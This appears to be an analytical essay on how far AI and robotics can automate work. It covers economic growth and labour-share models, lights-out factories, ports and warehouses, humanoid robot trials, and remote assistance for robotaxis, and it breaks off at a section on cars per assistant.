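Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that automating almost everything is very different from automating everything. His forecasts of explosive progress concerned AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology. If people still had to do some of that work, the pace of progress would depend on how fast they did it. The weak-link arithmetic supports his argument. With σ at 0.5, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the cap on output from 100 to 10,000 times its starting level, but automating the last 1% removes the cap.

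Jones agrees that much faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. He expects this to take decades, partly because of the history of computing. Computers became about 100 million times more powerful without raising America's long-run growth rate above 2% a year, because people still had to decide what to compute.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argued in 2026 that human work will persist, gives more weight to control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor predicted that a growing share of jobs would consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as industrial workers moved from physical work to operating machines. They thought poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. This gives firms a reason to keep people even when AI can do the underlying task. The argument is weaker if AI can also learn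 to supervise, or if Bainbridge was right that people cannot effectively check a machine that is faster and better than they are.

Critics of the weak-link models reply that AI is now too general for past automation to be a good guide. Combine harvesters and spreadsheets each did a narrow range of tasks, so engineers had to build a new machine or program to automate others. A system that can learn most tasks might automate the remaining ones together. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

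Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes the critics' case in detail. It forecasts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030 and that economic growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. He accepts their model and thinks it would produce his forecast with his assumptions. In his view, the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human.

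That is a better objection than saying AI will change the elasticity itself, because cheap software, however capable, does not make wiring less essential to a house. General-purpose AI could instead change how quickly machines learn to do the wiring. His 2030 date is still a forecast about robots, and his evidence for it comes largely from progress on cognitive tasks and demonstrations of dexterity.

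For edge cases, a more important weakness of the models is that Jones and Tonetti keep the list of essential tasks fixed and let only the methods change. Engineers can sometimes remove a task altogether. For example, a factory can throw away a doubtful plastic part instead of having someone inspect it, because the product can be made without the human inspection that the old process required. An elasticity estimated from decades when firms had plenty of human labour may understate how far they would redesign production if human labour were the only limit on output.

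Slow automation does not guarantee good wages either. *Data-Driven Automation* (Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, 2026) models machines that improve as they gather data. Even when the economy is heading for full automation, the share of tasks done by people shrinks slowly, as a power of time. This resembles the long tail, in which a dwindling number of human tasks persists for a long time. Yet growth still explodes in the model, and wages stagnate in the long run.

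Weak links can also be non-human. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the limits after 2030. If electricity limits output, the owners of power stations collect the income that goes to workers in the CES example. Pascual Restrepo assumes that compute can do all the work essential to growth, and finds that the labour share tends to zero, the opposite limit from the CES example.

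## Economic models in which human work stops mattering

People earn most of the income in the weak-link example because machines never learn to do their tasks. Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, drops that assumption in *We Won't be Missed*. He asks what happens to output and pay once computers can do every kind of work, even if people remain cheaper at some of it.

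In his model, people and compute can both do a task, and their contributions add up:

X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of the task that gets done, L is the labour spent on it, Q is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute needed to match one worker. If α is 100 for a certain repair, 100 units of compute replace one repairer. Each task has its own α, and an infinite α would mean no amount of compute could do the task.

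Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the total supply of compute grows without limit. The first assumption covers physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and work that seems to need a human touch. He argues that people would accept an AI therapist that was always available and knew them perfectly, although it might use so much compute that human therapists stayed in business.

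Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work also grows or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods, national security and policing. Supplementary work can stay fixed in amount and bounded in price while the rest of the economy grows. As examples, he suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

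Repairing power stations and defending a country would therefore count as bottleneck work. In the weak-link models, such work is valuable because it is essential, but in Restrepo's model, machines end up doing it for that same reason.

### Why comparative advantage does not protect pay

According to the principle of comparative advantage, two countries gain from trade if each concentrates on what it does relatively well, even if one is better at everything. People might therefore expect to keep the tasks that computers do relatively badly.

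Suppose that each unit of output requires one unit of software and one repair. One unit of compute can write one unit of software, but a repair takes 100 units of compute. There are 100 workers, and each can produce one unit of either. The workers should all do repairs, which provides 100 repairs. Once compute has written 100 units of software, more software is useless without more repairs, so most additional compute should go to repairs, even though it is bad at them. From then on, each worker is worth the 100 units of compute his repair saves, and total output is (Q + 100 × 100)/101, where Q is now all the compute in the economy.

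| Total compute | Output | Pay per worker | Labour share | Output lost if half the workers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 109 | 0.99 | 91% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 198 | 0.99 | 50% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 1,089 | 0.99 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.5% |

Output grows about 90-fold from the top row to the bottom, but pay does not change. Comparative advantage still determines what the workers do, but compute sets the price of their work. The last column illustrates Restrepo's title. He writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". The column assumes that compute has time to take over the missing workers' repairs, so a sudden walkout could do more damage.

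Restrepo proves the general result for any economy in which doubling all labour and compute doubles output. Compute eventually does all types of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. Output then grows as fast as compute, while labour's share of income tends to zero. If compute also does scientific research, output grows faster than compute but does not explode as it does in some of Jones and Tonetti's simulations.

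His rough figures suggest that this is far away. A human brain may perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and all the world's computers about 10²¹. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain provides, eight billion people still provide 80,000 to 8 million times as much as the computers. World compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and has grown about a thousandfold since. In the model, it would have to grow a thousandfold roughly twice more before the labour share fell below half. The comparison is crude, because a machine may need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same job.

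### The cap on wages

Suppose a plant loses $1 million an hour whenever a technician's job goes undone, and $40 an hour of compute could do that job equally well. The technician cannot earn much more than $40 an hour, because the owner would buy the compute instead. The technician's pay depends on the cost of the next best way to get the job done, rather than on the loss the job prevents.

This cap holds only if the replacement is ready. If installing it takes three hours, a technician who walks out can cost the plant $3 million, and the owner would pay a lot to prevent that. An owner who foresees a walkout can keep the compute on standby.

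Workers in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than what it would cost to replace them with machines, because otherwise somebody would automate the jobs. A receptionist might keep working because a machine receptionist would cost more, but would get no share of economic growth.

Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they would in a world without AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce as before. In the repair example, 100 workers without any compute would have to divide themselves between software and repairs, and would earn 0.5 each instead of 0.99. The argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. It also applies only to workers as a group, and some individuals could lose a great deal.

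How workers lose depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, machines take over gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but algorithms are lacking, a breakthrough can automate a task suddenly. People whose tasks machines can't yet do then earn a large premium, which disappears once machines can do the last of those tasks. A person who handles exceptions could be in this position. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, compares this to American data-centre construction, where workers earn about 32% more than on other building projects. But any building boom raises wages, so the premium is weak evidence for the model.

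### Scarce materials and slow transitions

In *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace everyone. Sports fans, for example, pay to watch human struggle, so a robot athlete would not be a substitute. Restrepo's conclusion about growth still largely holds, because they show that output can grow without limit if compute can do enough tasks, even if it can't do all of them. Sport could stay human while the rest of the economy expanded. Even a large number of jobs that only humans can do would therefore not be enough to keep the labour share up.

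Their objection about materials is more serious for growth. If rare earth minerals run short, doubling labour and compute will not double output, and AI would have to find substitutes for materials, space and energy as well as for people. A shortage would not necessarily help workers, since the income from a scarce mineral goes to whoever owns the mine.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but the economy is already partly automated, and wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to stop paying people what their work is worth.

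Growth in compute may also slow. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while the gain from more efficient hardware was equivalent to a 45-fold increase.

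People may stay cheaper than machines for a long time, even for tasks that machines can do. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Restrepo's limit could therefore be correct but have little bearing on people's working lives.

### Physical tasks

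Moravec's paradox is the observation that some things people do effortlessly, such as walking and handling objects, are harder for computers than mathematics. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, uses it to argue that labour could keep a positive share of income. Restrepo's model already lets the automation cost, α, vary between tasks, although Bara describes it as the same for every task and presents his own argument as a departure. High costs alone only delay the fall of labour's share towards zero, so Bara's conclusion depends on changing Restrepo's premises. Labour's share can stay positive if compute stops growing before it can cover some essential physical task, or if no amount of compute can do that task.

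In Bara's numerical example, physical and cognitive work each receive half of all income, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If compute grows about 22% a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years, and the labour share falls to 50%. It stays there until machines can also do the physical work, after about 92 years, and then falls to zero. If compute doubled every year, machines could do the physical work after about 27 years. These dates are only illustrations, since Bara sets the world's entire AI compute against the equivalent of just 500,000 full-time workers.

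### Verification as the last human task

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reply directly to Restrepo that "humans will indeed be missed". They argue that once AI agents can do most work cheaply, the economy will be limited by people's capacity to check that work. Checking costs more when expert wages are high and when mistakes take a long time to show. A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to fail. Experience makes checking faster. Where automation is cheap but checking is too expensive, firms will be tempted to use agents without checking their work.

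In the model by Catalini and colleagues, people steer agents and deal with events outside the agents' experience, which is much the same as handling edge cases. This work keeps its value because of the form of the equations, which multiply it by routine work, with each raised to a fixed power, so output is zero without people. If every input earns what it adds to output, the people who check and steer receive a constant share of income however many agents there are. For example, that share is about 7% if a third of income goes to capital and the exponent on human checking is 0.1.

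They also define this work as whatever nobody can yet measure. Once a check becomes measurable, such as when software has to pass an automatic test, they reclassify it as routine work that agents can do. The model therefore cannot show that some human checking will always be essential, because it assumes this from the start.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the checker may have the same blind spots as the agent. This is a good reason not to rely on two copies of one model, but a weaker argument against checkers that work differently. It hardly applies to mathematical proofs, which simple software can verify.

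Catalini and colleagues themselves call human oversight fragile. Automating junior work removes the practice through which people become experts, much as Bainbridge feared for later generations of plant operators. Experts' corrections also become training data for the systems that replace them. Firms will pay for checking only if they bear the cost of failures. When failures harm others instead, society may need verifiers whom no firm wants to employ.

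### Jobs that outlast labour income

A job can survive the automation of most of its tasks. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, assume that a job needs a person until machines can do all its core tasks. If machines can do a fraction β of all tasks, and a share p_τ of jobs have τ core tasks, the share of jobs that still need a person is

J = Σ p_τ(1 − β^τ)

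The term β^τ is the chance that machines can do all τ core tasks in a job. When β is 0.9, 10% of jobs with one core task still need a person, compared with 65% of jobs with ten. When β reaches 0.99, those figures fall to 1% and about 10%.

Total labour income can collapse while the average income in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises. If there are 1,000 jobs with ten core tasks each, and every job still done by a person pays $100,000, then raising β from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the number of jobs done by people from 96 to 10. Their total pay falls from $9.6 million to $1 million, while the average stays the same.

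Average income per job holds steady in the model only because more labour goes into each remaining job. If the supply of labour is constant and total labour income falls to zero, so does the wage per hour. The formula assumes that hard tasks are scattered at random across jobs. If they cluster in the same jobs, fewer jobs will need a person. In the extreme case, where machines become able to do all the tasks in a job at the same time, only 10% of jobs still need a person at a β of 0.9, however many tasks each job has.

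Labour income does not collapse if AI and other capital make people more productive at their remaining tasks as fast as those tasks disappear. If the human share of tasks halved every five years, the income from each remaining task would have to double every five years.

Edhan and Hellman also point out that workers' savings help to pay for automation. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from capital and AI income can finance further automation on their own. This can happen while people still do essential work, so owners might stop needing workers' savings before they stop needing workers' labour.

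### What decides between a share near 1 and a share near 0

Whether human work stops mattering depends on whether a finite amount of compute can, given enough time, do each essential task. In the repair example, it can, and the labour share falls towards zero. If no amount of compute could make a repair, output would stay at 100 forever and the workers would receive all of it.

The elasticity of substitution matters in the long run mainly if some essential task stays human. In that case, as machine output grows without limit, the labour share tends to 1 if the elasticity is below 1 and to zero if it is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the share stays constant, as in Bara's example. Wages can rise even while the labour share falls. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share once the elasticity exceeds 1 but lowers wages only once it exceeds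 about 3.

A low elasticity of substitution between tasks may even speed up people's replacement. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, when tasks are hard to substitute, the economy has to keep producing more of the tasks machines do badly, which supplies the data machines need to improve. People then keep the last tasks only because compute costs more than they do. When tasks are easier to substitute, some may never generate enough data to be automated, and wages can grow without limit instead of stagnating.

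New kinds of work could also raise the labour share. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new human tasks and about 60% if new tasks offset the lost ones. Under Restrepo's premises, however, machines would eventually be able to do the new tasks too.

The most useful data would be the full cost, including robots, energy and human supervision, of having machines do the last human tasks to the same standard. Bara suggests comparing automation costs for physical and cognitive tasks. For edge cases, researchers could track the cost of repairs and of resolving unfamiliar stops. One success, however expensive, would show that a machine can do a task at finite cost and so refute the claim that the task will always stay human. Repeated failures could not prove that claim, because they would not show that the cost is infinite.

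Another test is whether people's pay keeps rising with the output that depends on them, as it should if they are a true weak link, or stops rising near the cost of a machine replacement, as it should if Restrepo is right. Employers could test the claim about verification by planting errors in AI agents' work, comparing how many human and AI checkers find, and seeing whether the AI checkers miss the errors the agents tend to make.

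## What people still do in highly automated factories, warehouses and ports

General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on plants and equipment in the 1980s, partly on robots, hoping to catch up with Japanese carmakers. At its Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985, robots sometimes painted each other instead of the cars, and the line stopped while technicians looked for faults. Toyota ran a factory in Fremont, California, that it owned jointly with GM. The factory had less automation and employed many people whom GM had laid off, yet it built cars with fewer hours of labour than comparable GM plants.

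Tesla bought the Fremont factory in 2010 and later had similar trouble with its Model 3. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla tore out a network of conveyors that had never worked properly. One robot was supposed to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs but kept failing to pick up the fluffy material. Engineers could not hear a difference between cars with and without the mats, so Tesla stopped using them.

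GM and Tesla failed because they installed machines that could not yet cope with ordinary variation in materials and parts. Neither failure proves that people had to keep doing the work, and robots now do most of the painting in car plants.

### Lights-out factories

The German engineering company Siemens defines a "dark" or "lights-out" factory as one that needs no workers on site, according to VnExpress's *No lights, no workers*. This is a lower standard than full automation, because a factory can meet it while people control the machines from another building.

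The Japanese robot maker FANUC opened its first fully automated line in 2001. By 2003, its factory near Mount Fuji could run for up to a month without supervision, with robots building about 50 more robots a day. Parts still had to arrive, finished robots had to leave, and people presumably came back to do maintenance. Conditions at FANUC were favourable because metal parts keep their shape, the company designed both the product and the machines that made it, and a machine tool that stops in an empty building endangers nobody.

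Philips' shaver factory at Drachten, in the Netherlands, another standard example of heavy automation, is not a lights-out factory. John Markoff of the New York Times reported in 2012 that it had 128 robot arms and several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as at a Chinese plant where Philips' workers assembled shavers by hand. Popular accounts also give 128 robots, but only nine people, who check quality at the end of the line. The nine may be just the quality checkers, not the whole workforce.

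New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* describes the company's phone plant in Changping, Beijing, as 100% automated, with nobody working on the production lines and software that diagnoses and fixes problems. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, made a narrower claim in July 2024, that "100% of the key processes are automated". People could still be loading components, changing a line over to a new model and settling disputes about quality, if Xiaomi doesn't count those processes as key.

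A group from Tsinghua University (2025) toured the phone line in April 2025 and reported that Xiaomi's equipment automates maintenance, "reducing manual oversight", which suggests that some oversight remained. All About Industries, a trade publication, writes that the factory completes a phone every second, or more than 31 million a year, which is over three times its stated capacity of 10 million. The same publication says that Xiaomi's press office now uses the term "dark factory" less often because Western media dwell on the lost jobs.

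SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* reports that Xiaomi's plant cost about 2.4 billion yuan ($330 million) and has 11 lines. The cost works out to roughly $33 per phone of annual capacity. Without a count of employees, contractors and visiting technicians, nobody outside the company can say how much labour the automation replaced.

Xiaomi's car plant is easier to assess because reporters have been inside. VnExpress cites a figure of more than 700 robots, with a car leaving the line every 76 seconds and few workers in sight. KrASIA puts the number at 1,000 and describes a visit where robots played key roles in all six processes, from pressing and casting to final assembly. People may still do part of the work in those processes, and visitors may not see workers in other halls or on other shifts.

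### Night visits and control rooms

Chinese state media have published many accounts of such factories in 2026. For the Xinhua report *探访“黑灯工厂”*, 武 and 洪 (2026) visited a machine-tool workshop in Shenyang at 10 p.m. and saw hardly anyone. Driverless carts delivered workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms clamped the pieces in place. A manager told them that each worker used to look after at most two machines, loading and unloading them by hand, and that the automated line had raised efficiency by 50%.

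The workshop's AI also monitors important areas for open flames and for people smoking, which suggests that people are sometimes there. A visitor at night cannot see how many people set up tools, inspect parts or repair machines during the day, and running unattended at night is much easier if a day shift has prepared everything.

The same reporters visited an ore-processing plant owned by the steel company Ansteel. Robots inspect and clean around two large mills, and staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. By Siemens' definition, the plant could count as dark, but people still run it. They now work away from the dust and noise, and perhaps fewer of them are needed.

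Other accounts leave out the staff. *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (闫, 2026) reports that an "unmanned" line at the electronics company TCL produces an air conditioner every seven seconds, but this is one line within a large industrial park. Xinhua's *Inside Xi'an's Smart "Lights-Out" Car Factory* (2026) reports that a plant owned by the carmaker Geely runs round the clock and can make 300,000 vehicles a year, but gives no headcount.

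Factories that give before-and-after figures tend to report a large reduction in workers, but not their complete removal. One Chinese dishwasher factory doubled its annual output from 3.5 million machines in 2015 to 7 million in 2021 with half as many workers, so output per worker quadrupled. If the factory repeated this twice more, it would make eight times as many dishwashers as in 2015 and still need an eighth of its 2015 workforce.

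### Ports and warehouses

Operators have run automated container terminals since the 1990s, so there is better evidence on how they compare with manual ones. The consultancy McKinsey reported in 2018 that automation cut terminals' operating costs by 15% to 35% but reduced productivity by 7% to 15%. It listed handling exceptions among the main difficulties. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones.

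Some terminals perform well above these averages. When the automated terminal at Qingdao, in China, opened in 2017, its managers told Chinese media that nine people could do unloading work that had previously taken 60. The count probably leaves out mechanics and software engineers, but even with a generous allowance for them, the terminal would need far fewer workers.

At automated terminals, cranes that stack containers in the yard can run by themselves for most of a move. An operator in an office takes over when a container is out of position or has to go onto a truck with a driver nearby, and one person can serve several cranes this way. Other workers are still needed on the ship or the quay. Dockworkers fasten containers with rods and remove the locks that hold them together, including rusted locks that can't be freed by remote control. Technicians plug in and look after refrigerated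 containers.

Warehouses divide their exceptions in much the same way. In 2025 Amazon said that its Vulcan robot, which has a sense of touch, could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses, about as fast as its employees. The robot is supposed to recognise items it can't move and leave them to a person. These exceptions are predictable, so Amazon can plan staffing around them.

If a robot can't tell where one parcel ends and the next begins, a remote helper can look at the image and mark a place to grip. Plus One Robotics, an American company that offers this service, has said that one person can supervise up to 50 robots. If each robot makes 1,000 picks an hour and each request takes ten seconds, that person can answer 360 requests an hour out of 50,000 picks, so the robots must manage at least 99.3% of picks on their own. A remote helper can't retrieve a parcel that has fallen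 under the conveyor, so somebody has to be on site for that.

Companies rarely publish exception rates, and published rates are hard to compare because one company may count every request for help while another counts only the stops that delay an order.

### Humanoid robots on car lines

General-purpose robots could take over some of this physical work. In 2025 the American company Figure finished an 11-month pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its humanoids took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* says the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, working ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday.

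The robots had to load three parts in each cycle and finish within 84 seconds, a rate of about 43 cycles an hour. Figure's totals work out to an average of only 24 cycles an hour. This gap does not prove that the robots missed the target, because they may have been waiting for the rest of the line, or the hours may include slower early work. Figure also aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and for nobody to have to pause or reset a robot during a shift. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that there were two robots and that Figure released no data on how well they met these goals.

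The robots also broke down, and their hardware failed most often in the forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space. These failures led Figure to improve the wrist electronics in its next model by removing a circuit board and some moving cables. People carried out both the repairs and the redesign.

A year later, Google DeepMind announced a model that converts camera images and instructions into a robot's movements (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). DeepMind and Mercedes-Benz tested it on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where humanoid robots made by the American company Apptronik picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that 96% figure and describes the trial as a proof of concept.

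宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that, according to Apptronik's chief executive, a few weeks of extra training improved the model markedly and performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real lines. This is encouraging, because robots often do much worse outside the laboratory. DeepMind did not disclose how many trials there were, how long they lasted or how fast the line ran. If there were only 50 trials, a 96% success rate would mean 48 successes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 86% to above 99%.

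### What 96% success means for a shift

BMW's required cycle time of 84 seconds is a realistic basis for estimating how much human help such a robot would need. A ten-hour shift has room for about 429 cycles. If each cycle succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, the expected number of failed cycles is 429(1 − p), and the chance of a shift with no failures is p⁴²⁹.

| Success per cycle | Failed cycles per shift | Average running time between failures | Chance of a shift with no failures |
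|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 17 | 35 minutes | 1 in 40 million |
| 99% | 4.3 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 1.3% |
| 99.9% | 0.43 | 23 hours | 65% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 233 hours | 96% |

At 96%, a person would have to step in about 17 times a shift, unless the robot noticed and corrected some of its own mistakes. If the 96% applies to each part and a cycle has three parts, there would be about 51 failures a shift, or one every 12 minutes. A robot that just met Figure's 99% target at BMW would fail about four times a shift, so it could meet Figure's other goal, avoiding human intervention, only by recovering from nearly every failure itself.

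Suppose a person takes two minutes to clear each failure. In Garicano's formula from the economic models, a period is now one 84-second cycle, so h is 120/84, or about 1.4. With F at 0.96, one person can serve at most 17 robots, and would spend the whole shift going from one stopped robot to the next. That would be a large reduction in labour, even though a 96% success rate sounds too low for a factory.

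Lost production may be a bigger obstacle than wages. If five such robots worked in sequence and any failure stopped the line, there would be about 86 stops in 429 cycles. At two minutes each, these would add nearly three hours to a ten-hour shift. Failures are less disruptive when robots sort brackets, as they did for Mercedes-Benz, because a stock of filled containers can keep the line moving while someone fixes the problem.

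The calculation treats each failure as independent, but in a real plant, a bad batch of brackets or a misaligned camera could cause many failures in a row.

### Robots and the work that is left

The people who remain in automated factories mostly clear jams, change tools, fix machines and do other jobs that are less regular than sorting brackets. Robots are much less consistent at such jobs than at routine work.

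In DeepMind's own results, success rates vary widely by task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the same model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took a hanging cup down and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The previous model had never managed the toolbox or dustpan task. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* summarises charts showing that an earlier DeepMind system had a 92% success rate at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in. That difference matters for repairs, because a robot that failed to reassemble a machine after taking it apart would leave it in a worse state.

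Language models can now control robots too, usually by writing and running code. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

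Astra fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor in all ten attempts. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. The 61% average is therefore a poor guide to performance on any particular job. Even the perfect score on the conveyor is weak evidence of reliability, because ten successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%. The test is more informative about adaptability because it allowed only five practice runs, and a factory would gain a lot from a robot that could learn a new product that quickly.

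Tests on physical robots show similar results. XDOF, a robotics company, runs 16 tasks on two-armed robots, 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model was the first AI in the test to tie a knot in a rope and the first to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. Tesla's robot failed to handle soft materials in 2018, so progress on them is relevant to factories.

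Robots are still slow and expensive at hard tasks. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on another benchmark that uses real robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing charges. A technician who costs $60 an hour could work for nearly two hours for the same amount.

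This comparison may not last. Playground, which ranks robot-control systems, calculates that the leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed rival doubled about every five months for two years, but have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. If the faster pace continued for another year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, taking about three minutes and costing $12 for each. At the slower pace, it would finish about a quarter of them. Three months of data are not much to extrapolate from. Playground's odds also only compare systems with each other, and don't measure how often a person has to rescue a robot.

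Even the 90% success rate in the optimistic projection would be low for unattended work. That rate would be good enough if the robot worked under supervision, called a technician when it failed, and did no damage in failed attempts. The technician would then see only the hardest tenth of the repairs, as in the division of labour Garicano described, and would get less practice, as Bainbridge feared.

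### People outside the factory

Robots also create work for people who are not on a factory's staff. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that a person typically controls a robot remotely while it does a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. When the robot company 1X began taking orders for its Neo home robot in October 2025, it planned to have employees operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned.

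The labour in this kind of training goes into teaching a task, so its share of the total falls as more robots use the same recordings. It could fall further if language models can learn from a handful of practice runs, as they did in the simulated tests. Remote operation, by contrast, takes labour for as long as the robot needs an operator.

Suppliers are another source of hidden labour. Photographs in Xinhua's *Production in full swing across China* (2026) show robots sewing cuffs in one city, but people assembling car transmissions in another, checking a semiconductor wafer in a third and putting together humanoid robots in Qingdao. A car plant could run in the dark and still depend on parts that people make elsewhere. If it started buying components that it used to make, its headcount would fall even if each car took as much labour in total as before.

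Site studies also can't show whether the remaining workers are hard to replace or just cheaper than machines. A technician the owner could replace through an agency counts the same in a staff list as the only one who understands the control software.

A more revealing measure would be how long a site keeps working after everyone leaves. FANUC's figure in 2003 was up to a month, while Deere's driverless tractor initially needed a visit every eight hours. An owner who expects a strike could extend this time by stockpiling parts and keeping spare machines ready, so the figure would need an explanation of what eventually stops the site and who can restart it.

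## How often robotaxis and AI agents still need a person

Robotaxis drive on open streets, so they meet a wider range of exceptions than factory robots do. The world's commercial robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). Most of the public evidence on how much human help robotaxis need comes from American operators, especially Waymo, a sister company of Google.

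### How remote assistance works

When a Waymo car reaches roadworks where the cones could be closing either of two lanes, its software can send a remote assistant a question about which lane is closed. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. The assistant then picks a lane or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the software checks the answer against current conditions before using it, and that the car may still stop if it finds no safe way forward.

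The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo reports that the car usually finds the answer before the assistant replies. Assistants reply within seconds on average. The assistant then returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car in the fleet. Assistants are in the loop briefly, for one decision, when a car requests help, but they are not on the loop, because nobody watches a particular car.

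A system that relies on human assistants has to cope when none responds. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the US senator Edward Markey that its trucks then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance, and a delay in the video can cause a crash. Waymo does not use it. The company has built a tool that lets staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 it had used this only in training. Tesla told Markey in a letter that its staff can, as a last resort, take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. The company says this avoids waiting for somebody to come and move the car.

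When remote help fails, someone has to go to the car. Waymo has roadside crews for this, but police officers and firefighters sometimes get there first. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer who had to move a Waymo during the response to a shooting. He took about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute more, while talking to Waymo, to switch off the self-driving system and drive the car into a garage.

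All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned said their software would reject dangerous advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, cites federal investigators' finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Software can reject advice that conflicts with what it has detected, such as a path through a cyclist, but this safeguard is weaker when the car asked for help because it did not understand the scene.

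### Cars per assistant

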